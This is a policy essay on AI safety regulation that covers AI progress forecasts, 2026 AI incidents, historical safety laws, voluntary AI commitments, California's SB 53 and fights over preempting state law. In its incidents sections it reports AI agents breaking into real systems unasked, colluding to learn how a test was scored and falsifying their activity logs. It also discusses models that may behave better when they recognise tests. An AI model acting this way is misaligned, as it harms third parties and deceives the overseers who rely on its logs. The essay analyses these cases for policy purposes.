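Anthropic's eighteen-month warning of October 2024 has a mixed record that leans towards success. Its forecast about hacking came true almost exactly on time, when the company announced Mythos in April 2026. Nobody has reported a biological attack made with AI's help. But in a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure marginal risk directly by comparing people who have a model's help with people who don't. He added that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. Outsiders cannot check most of these claims, which support rules that Amodei favours. Anthropic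 also predicted that delay would lead to badly designed emergency laws, but Congress had still passed no AI safety law by mid-November 2026.

### Forecasters expected less than they got

Sceptics often say that the industry exaggerates how fast AI is improving. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with results. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

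Todd's own forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

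Todd has long argued that AI might advance quickly, and he chose which forecasts to score, but the errors are large and include his own. His figures weaken one common argument that AI risks are speculative, that the necessary abilities are decades away. They don't show that those abilities will cause disasters. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now.

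Karpf makes the current version of the sceptics' argument in *A few notes on the state of AI right now* (2026). He accepts that today's systems exist but rejects the predictions built on them. AI "isn't vaporware" (a product that its seller announces but never delivers), he writes, but "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is". Todd's figures are evidence against this position, since predictions about AI abilities have recently tended to come true early.

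### "Science fiction" and the events of 2026

Midha's 2024 remark was a fair description of the past, because no AI system had caused a catastrophe by then. It has been a poor forecast for one kind of danger, AI systems that attack real targets without anyone asking them to.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot".

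A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Anthropic's models have also done this kind of thing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. Its *An alignment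 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during separate tests by the British government's AI Security Institute.

The two rates differ so much because they measure different things. In most of the 481 million records, the model probably had no chance to attack anyone, but the British testers had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and switched off its cyber safeguards. Neither rate measures how often an ordinary customer's agent would misbehave.

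Opponents can reasonably argue that these were testing accidents and that better isolation would prevent them. Anthropic made a similar argument to Congress, describing its incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later withdrew it, according to a critic whose list Mowshowitz reprints. The British institute's follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026), is evidence against the argument. When researchers replayed the situation and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often.

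The cryptography findings of December 5 are evidence about what AI models can do, but no harm has been reported. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They did not name the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much online finance.

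These findings are the best answer so far to the argument about marginal risk. An attacker can't find an unpublished weakness in a textbook or through a search engine. But defenders also benefited, because the developers found the flaws first and told the American government. That outcome depended on which laboratories found them first and what they chose to do.

| Harm | Reported by December 5, 2026 |
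|---|---|
| AI agents break into real systems without instructions to do so | Yes, several times |
| AI agents affect real people or organisations during tests | Yes, mostly with minor direct effects |
| Models find serious security flaws that experts had missed | Yes, with no reported exploitation of the cryptographic ones |
| A cyberattack by or with AI on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million of damage | No |
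| Mass casualties from a weapon made with AI's help | No |
| Lasting loss of human control over an AI system | No |

SB 1047 and SB 53 were written mainly for the harms in the last three rows. Opponents can still say that nobody has observed these, and the evidence does not settle Mitchell's doubt about extinction. Supporters can say that the first three rows are what they would expect to see before such harms. The evidence is consistent with both views, but "science fiction" is a much less accurate description of the risks than it was in 2024. Broughel's case for resilience relied on early signs of trouble appearing before a catastrophe. Some have now appeared, so his argument now supports examining them rather than waiting.

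### How much risk remains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, was low. The previous edition had called it "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists. Anthropic lists reasons its assessment might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes and behave better during them.

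In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this section of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Material left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

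Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic shared extensive private data for a second review, which covered the danger that models will speed up AI research beyond what people can manage. That review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

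Both sides can quote these reviews. Sceptics can cite the verdict that the risk is low, and supporters can reply that limited ability is a poor long-term protection when models keep gaining abilities sooner than forecast. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring the risk of losing control is "nascent". Companies report how models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to pass those tests.

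A low risk rating offers little reassurance if the same method would probably give it even when the risk was high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers using today's methods would call the risk low 95 percent of the time when it is low and 80 percent of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, so a low rating should barely change a reader's estimate of the risk. A method that usually raised the alarm when the risk was high would make a low rating much more informative, whichever side of the debate it favoured.

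## Do safety rules reduce harm, and do voluntary promises?

A law against a real danger can still fail. Opponents of AI safety rules often predict that the rules won't work or will backfire, while supporters predict that companies won't restrain themselves without rules. Older industries have tried both laws and voluntary promises, and one of the longest American records concerns steamboats.

### Three steamboat laws

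In April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, and about 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board died or went missing. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July. Owners now needed a certificate from an inspector appointed by the local federal judge. Inspectors had to confirm that boilers were safe and lifeboats "suitable", but the law defined neither word.

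The judges who chose inspectors knew little about steam engines, and many people who did know about them were disqualified because they had money in boat building. Some judges therefore chose inspectors with doubtful credentials, and a boat that failed inspection in one district might pass in another. Explosions continued, and by the early 1850s they were killing hundreds of people a year.

Congress could have written a better law in 1838 using what engineers already knew. Earlier in the 1830s, the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, had used federal money to study why boilers burst and had proposed detailed rules, but lawmakers left most of them out.

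The 1852 act was much more specific. Congress passed it a month after the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing a rival down the Hudson, caught fire and at least 70 people died. The act listed the materials builders could use for boilers, capped steam pressure and required inspectors to test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure. Pilots and engineers needed licences, and passenger boats had to carry set numbers of lifeboats and life preservers.

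Explosions and deaths fell sharply during the rest of the decade. Some of the fall was probably luck, because Congress acted after unusually bad years and ordinary years would have looked better anyway. But the act dealt with known causes of explosions, such as weak metal and excess pressure, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

Enforcement was now the weak point, and it still depended on local officials. In April 1865 the owners of the *Sultana* and officials ignored existing rules, and the boat left port on the Mississippi with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, several times its legal limit. The boiler exploded near Memphis and killed well over 1,000 people, most of them Union soldiers going home from Confederate prison camps.

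In 1871 Congress created a national Steamboat Inspection Service, whose inspectors had to meet uniform qualifications. They could limit passenger numbers, license captains and investigate accidents. Boiler explosions on passenger boats became much rarer over the following decades, though better steel helped and many travellers had switched to trains. But in 1904 more than 1,000 people died when the *General Slocum* burned in New York, a few weeks after one of the service's inspectors had passed its rotten life preservers.

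The three laws are fairly good evidence that specific rules with competent inspectors reduce harm and that vague rules do little. But the laws all applied to one industry, and there was no unregulated group of similar boats for comparison.

### Cars, and drivers who take more risks

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. The first standards required features such as seat belts, padded dashboards and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Henry Ford II called many of the proposed standards "unreasonable, arbitrary and technically unfeasible" and said his company would have to close if it could not meet them. The company stayed open, and in 1977 he told a television interviewer that cars would not have become so safe "unless there had been a federal law". This is better evidence than his earlier prediction because he had no obvious reason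 to flatter the regulators.

Sam Peltzman, who had published a study of the 1962 drug amendments two years earlier, raised a more serious objection. His *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) argued that people drive more recklessly in safer cars because doing so is less dangerous for them. He fitted a model to death rates from 1947 to 1965, using factors such as income, alcohol consumption, speed and the share of young drivers, and projected it to 1972. Engineering studies implied that the standards should have cut occupants' deaths by about 20 percent, but Peltzman found that total deaths were no lower than his projection. Occupants were less likely to die in a given crash, but there were more crashes and more pedestrians died. He concluded that riskier driving had cancelled out essentially the whole benefit.

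His projection, like the one in his drug study, could change a lot with a small change to the model. It also combined vehicles the standards covered with vehicles they didn't, such as motorcycles, which were becoming more popular. Leon Robertson, an injury researcher, compared cars by the year they were built. Fewer occupants died in cars that met the federal standards, and there was no sign that those cars killed more pedestrians. Robertson estimated that the standards prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978.

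Later economists found some support for Peltzman's idea but not for his conclusion. Robert Crandall and John Graham reported in 1984 that drivers did take somewhat more risk, but that the standards still saved many lives. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state laws requiring seat belt use and found no significant evidence that belted drivers endangered others, though the belts saved fewer lives than the government had claimed.

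Whether a safety standard reduces deaths depends on how much of its benefit is lost to riskier driving. If a standard would cut deaths by 20 percent with driving unchanged, and riskier driving cancels a quarter of that gain, deaths still fall by 15 percent. The standard increases deaths only if riskier driving cancels more than the whole gain, and no one has shown that for cars.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety technologies had saved 613,501 lives since 1960, more than half of them through seat belts. The agency was assessing its own work, and manufacturers would have added some of these features without a law. Deaths per mile had also been falling for decades before 1966. Even if the true number is much lower for these reasons, the car standards are strong evidence against the claim that safety rules backfire.

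The benefits of an AI law could be offset in a similar way. Businesses might give AI agents more access to their systems because they assume that someone has checked the agents, which is the "false sense of security" Newsom warned about. Nobody has measured this effect, but the car studies suggest that a partial loss of the benefit is a better first guess than a total one.

### A promise without penalties

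The best-studied example of voluntary safety promises comes from the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American manufacturers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and emergency planning that every member of their trade association had to adopt. The association did not have outsiders check whether members followed the codes, and it expelled nobody for ignoring them.

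In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions: The Chemical Industry's Responsible Care Program* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed about 3,600 factories belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each factory had to report to the government with those of factories of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join the programme, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that without penalties the programme attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the work.

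Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the emissions data did not capture. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. But in a companion study they found that members' plants had roughly two-thirds fewer industrial accidents than comparable plants.

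A company pays for much of the damage when its own plant explodes, but slow pollution mostly harms its neighbours. That may explain why the same promise worked for explosions and not for pollution. If so, AI developers should be most likely to keep promises about risks to themselves, such as an embarrassing product failure, and least likely to keep promises about risks to strangers.

### What AI companies did with their promises

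In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and labelling AI-generated content. More companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had met them.

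The average company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments concerned public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the 16 don't build many models of their own, so a promise about weights barely applied to them. A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. Wang and colleagues note that the White House did not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and that outsiders cannot tell what companies would have done without them.

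The next round of promises, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, was more specific. Companies pledged to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Twenty companies eventually signed, but according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework.

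Publishing a safety framework is also easier than making strong commitments in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored 34 percent, Cohere's scored 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which leaves them free to do nothing. Some later versions made weaker commitments than earlier ones without explaining why.

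Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they judged a young field by the standards of industries with decades of practice. But they also calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion, so the median framework was weak even by the AI industry's own standards.

It is harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for having outsiders check. At the time, only Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had promised such checks.

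The prediction that voluntary promises fail has been about half right for AI. Most companies kept some of their promises, and the leading developers kept more than the rest. The most burdensome promises were often too vague for a company to clearly break.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 turned the promise to follow a safety framework into a legal duty. It added little paperwork, since companies that already disclosed the required information in the reports released with their models met the transparency rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Its effect depended on whether the duty would change what companies did.

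OpenAI's framework under the law, published in May 2026, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company published no tiers for its next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of at least three violations.

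OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under a different internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, but according to the Midas Project that policy does not cover loss of control. OpenAI might argue that it assigned the tiers privately. But outsiders could make a specific accusation only because the law required a written rule that they could compare with the company's conduct. If the accusation is right, OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations.

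#### Incidents the state did not hear about

California's incident-reporting rule, part of SB 53, failed its first big test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An official at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the episode "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law also did not cover the other break-ins that AI companies disclosed that summer.

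The statute defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks close to the fourth kind, but the state evidently didn't think it qualified.

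Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and he is probably right. The bill's final text would have required a report if a model acted on its own in a way that "demonstrably" raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was hurt. But an official could have disputed that the break-in raised that risk.

The public instead learned what happened from OpenAI and from investigators it let in. The investigators agreed to look at only 18 days, from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

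Nobody outside government can say how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the first anonymised summaries are due in 2027, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

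Soon afterwards, OpenAI asked for a stronger law, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company was under investigation and had reasons to look cooperative, but the duties it asked for would bind OpenAI itself.

#### Who may speak up

Insiders can fill some of the gaps that reporting rules leave. San Francisco Public Press compared drafts of SB 53 and found that amendments in early September 2025 narrowed its whistleblower protections. Earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, but the final law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical incidents. Contractors often outnumber employees at AI companies. Federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

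Sunny Gandhi, whose group co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise, saying companies had feared that trade secrets would leak if too many people qualified. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also makes the gap look smaller. SB 53's duties are binding, so anyone who reports a breach is reporting a violation of California law, which whistleblower protections cover. An employee who told the state about missing risk tiers would probably be protected from retaliation, but a contractor who reported a dangerous practice that broke no rule probably would not.

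*California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with requiring secure reporting channels and notices to employees about their rights.

#### A lawsuit under older law

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-ins. The suit rests on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*), both of which long predate SB 53. Bonta wants damages and a court order to stop the risky testing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory had found. By then, no enforcement action under SB 53 itself had become public.

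The suit gives some support to opponents who said existing law was enough, since a prosecutor found older statutes to use. But no court has ruled on whether those statutes apply, and Bonta acted only after the damage. He also had trouble getting the facts, a problem disclosure laws are meant to prevent. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages.

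#### What the Carnegie study wants fixed

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published six days before the suit, treats SB 53 as a first step. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build up the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates its own research. They also list basic choices the state still has to make, including which companies to cover, how detailed a framework must be and how to sort incident reports by urgency.

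The law was a disappointing source of evidence for later rules in its first year, because the most important evidence came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

The study also illustrates how few people understand both the technology and the law. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. One of its advisers, Dean Ball, now works for OpenAI. The judges who needed steamboat inspectors in 1838 also struggled to find experts with no stake in the industry.

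### Standards, inspectors and penalties

| Rule or promise | Standard | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat Act, 1838 | Vague | Local inspectors, some unqualified | Explosions continued |
| Steamboat Act, 1852 | Detailed | Inspectors with uneven local enforcement | Far fewer explosions, then the *Sultana* |
| Steamboat Act, 1871 | Detailed | One national service | Explosions much rarer, but the *General Slocum* burned |
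| Car standards, from 1966 | Detailed and testable | Federal agency that could order recalls | Many lives saved |
| Responsible Care | Broad codes | No outsiders during the 1990s | Slower cuts in pollution, fewer accidents |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly vague | Nobody | Average score of 53 percent |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Written by each company | Nobody | 8 of 20 published no framework |
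| SB 53 | Written by each company | Attorney general, after a breach | Alleged breaches, no known penalty |

The rules that worked best had detailed standards, inspectors who understood the machinery and an authority that could punish violations. Eight cases can't show which of these mattered most, and the laws with all three tended to come late, when engineers knew more. Regulators need that knowledge to write detailed standards. Congress could require a water-pressure test in 1852 because the test reliably revealed weak boilers. No comparable test yet shows that a frontier model is safe.

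Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for choosing disclosure over rigid technical requirements, which leaves developers room to experiment. The best argument for this design is that it lets the state learn about AI's risks before it writes a fuller law, as the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments came before the 1852 act. But the Institute examined boilers itself, whereas California relies mostly on what companies choose to report. SB 53 can inform a later law only if officials learn about failures such as the Hugging Face break-in. Outside auditors of the kind Illinois will require would help more than another published framework.

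### Does a computing threshold go out of date?

Opponents have predicted two opposite failures for a fixed computing threshold: catching harmless start-ups and missing dangerous models.

SB 1047 covered a new model only if it passed both a computing threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, it would have dropped below $100 million during 2025. From then on, the cost threshold would have decided which models the law covered, and the amount of computing that $100 million buys would have kept rising, to about 3×10^26 operations by 2029. The final bill would have covered fewer models of a given size each year, the opposite of what Andreessen Horowitz forecast.

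SB 53 doesn't use training cost to decide which developers it covers. By 2029 a start-up might cross the law's computing threshold for about $31 million, so opponents could be right that the lower tier of duties, which includes incident reports and a short report on each new model, will reach start-ups. Whether the heavier duties applied would still depend on the start-up's revenue.

There is better evidence for the other failure, that a computing threshold can miss powerful models. In early 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7, which it had trained for a few tens of millions of dollars with slightly less than 10^26 operations. The CSIS count of May 2026 found only OpenAI and xAI above that line, although Anthropic had announced Mythos the month before. Outsiders may have had no estimate for Mythos, or it may have needed less computing than the law assumes a dangerous model needs. Either explanation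 is a reason to doubt the threshold, which outsiders cannot check.

An early version of SB 1047 addressed this problem by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one above the threshold. Legislators removed the clause by the summer of 2024 under pressure from critics. The clause would have tracked danger better than a count of operations, but it would have made it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied to them.

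California's Department of Technology can advise legislators on redefining which companies SB 53 covers, according to the state Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The department cannot change the threshold itself, so any update has to go through the Legislature, where the arguments about start-ups would resume.

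## Which arguments predict what lawmakers do

A forecast that turns out to be wrong can still help pass or kill a bill, because lawmakers vote before anyone can check it. Whether lawmakers act on an argument is therefore a separate question from whether it is true.

### Ninety-eight lobbying fights

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 98 issues, ranging from trade with China to payments for social workers, for about four years each. The researchers collected the issues between 1999 and 2002. They drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist from each to name the last issue they had dealt with. This method picks up proposals that fail unnoticed, which journalists and scholars miss because they usually study the fights that reach a vote or the front page.

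Policy stayed the same on nearly seven issues in ten after two years and on about six in ten after four. Large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Resources made little difference to which side won. The side with more of a given resource, such as campaign contributions or members, got its way between 45 and 56 percent of the time, depending on the resource. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure.

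One reason is that rich and poor groups often joined the same side. Another is that when one side mobilised, its rivals usually did too. Money may still do harm, because existing policy may already reflect earlier lobbying. According to a Cato Institute review of the book, the researchers also argue that the concerns of the poor never reach Congress's agenda.

They also recorded which arguments people made on 172 of the 214 sides in these disputes.

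| Argument | Sides defending existing policy | Sides seeking change |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal or current policy is, or isn't, workable | 69% | 74% |
| It promotes or blocks a widely shared goal | 59% | 65% |
| It raises or lowers costs outside government | 48% | 57% |
| It raises or lowers costs to government | 17% | 39% |
| The question needs more study | 17% | 5% |
| A crisis is, or isn't, coming | 3% | 8% |
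| Only negative arguments | 45% | 24% |

Defenders of existing policy could just raise doubts about a proposal, while people seeking change usually had to both criticize the policy and argue for their own plan. Hardly anyone warned of a crisis, even though some of the interviews took place after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The researchers think lobbyists avoid dramatic claims because the officials they meet know the subject well and would stop trusting them. The two sides did not always address the same subjects. When one side argued about whether a policy would work, the other took up that subject in 33 of 51 cases, but it responded to only one of seven arguments about a crisis.

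These figures show which arguments people chose, not which ones worked. Most of the issues also got almost no press coverage, unlike AI. The finding that best applies to AI is that existing law usually survives. State AI bills fit this pattern. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, about 12 percent.

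### Newsom's two decisions

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for reasons the bill's opponents had already given. The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, and that the bill might reduce innovation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he also complained that the bill ignored how people used a system and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. Yet he accepted the supporters' main premise, writing that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe".

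Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, sharply criticized the preference for regulating uses. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* he argued that nobody could enforce use limits on the users of an unsafe system, "let alone on the systems themselves".

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, whatever people use them for, even though he had objected to this in his veto message. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's release ban, shutdown requirement and audits. A forecaster who took the veto message literally would have expected another veto, but judging the bill by how much it demanded of developers would have led to the right prediction.

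By then, Newsom's working group had also issued its report, and Congress had just declined to stop states from legislating on AI. When he signed SB 53, Newsom said that it protected the public while letting the industry thrive, and that it would build trust in AI. Hirschman called this kind of argument the synergy illusion.

### The fight over overriding the states

Disputes over preemption reverse the usual roles. States already have the power to regulate AI, so the technology industry has to argue for change, while supporters of state rules can concentrate on raising doubts about the change.

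In May 2025 the House passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium's supporters warned of a patchwork of state laws and of losing to China. Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a shorter version with exceptions for laws protecting children and artists, then abandoned the deal, saying Congress should not block the states before it had passed protections of its own. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete the moratorium.

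That margin makes senators look more united than they were, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to delete it once the deal had collapsed. The arguments that defeated it were about children, artists and states' rights, and had little to do with catastrophe.

Republicans tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, called the plan "AI amnesty" and blamed AI products for deaths, discrimination and higher energy bills (*ALERT*, 2025). Congress left the measure out of its annual defence bill.

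President Trump then signed the December executive order, citing the patchwork of state laws, the burden on start-ups and the race with foreign adversaries. The order changed no state statute, and even the federal law it recommended would leave state child safety laws alone.

The month before, CCIA had argued for preemption with an estimate by its chief economist that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Congress has not passed a preemption statute since.

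### Colorado, Connecticut and Brussels

Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered employers, lenders, landlords and others that used AI to make important decisions about people. Governor Jared Polis signed it while openly worrying about its effect on innovation and about a national patchwork of state laws. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026, and in May 2026, before it had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits, cost complaints and the governor's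 doubts were all reasons to weaken the law, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

The European Commission also retreated. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that companies did not yet have the technical standards they needed to comply, and that simpler rules would help Europe compete. The May 2026 amendment left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which already had a code of practice.

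Opponents used similar arguments elsewhere and lost. CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it. In California, the Chamber of Commerce complained of vague definitions in SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Newsom signed that bill on the last possible day, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). He had signed three bills on children's online safety almost three weeks earlier.

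Complaints about cost seem to have worked better than general warnings about a patchwork of laws, especially where opponents could point to something specific that was missing, such as the European standards. This is a tentative reading of a few cases, and they aren't independent, because lawmakers in one place watch what happens in another.

### The House bill changes three times

The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan offered each side something. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois frontier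 laws as "federalized". The sponsors cited the need for uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Trahan added that threats from AI were "here and growing by the day".

Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by state laws into a federal maximum. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that the harm from its sweeping preemption would outweigh the good in the rest.

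In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The only new duties it would stop states from imposing on developers concern risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the change left states free to act on child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and had won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

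On November 19, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan published a summary of a third version with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Companies could still face different rules in different states, which industry wanted to end. By late November she had not released the full text.

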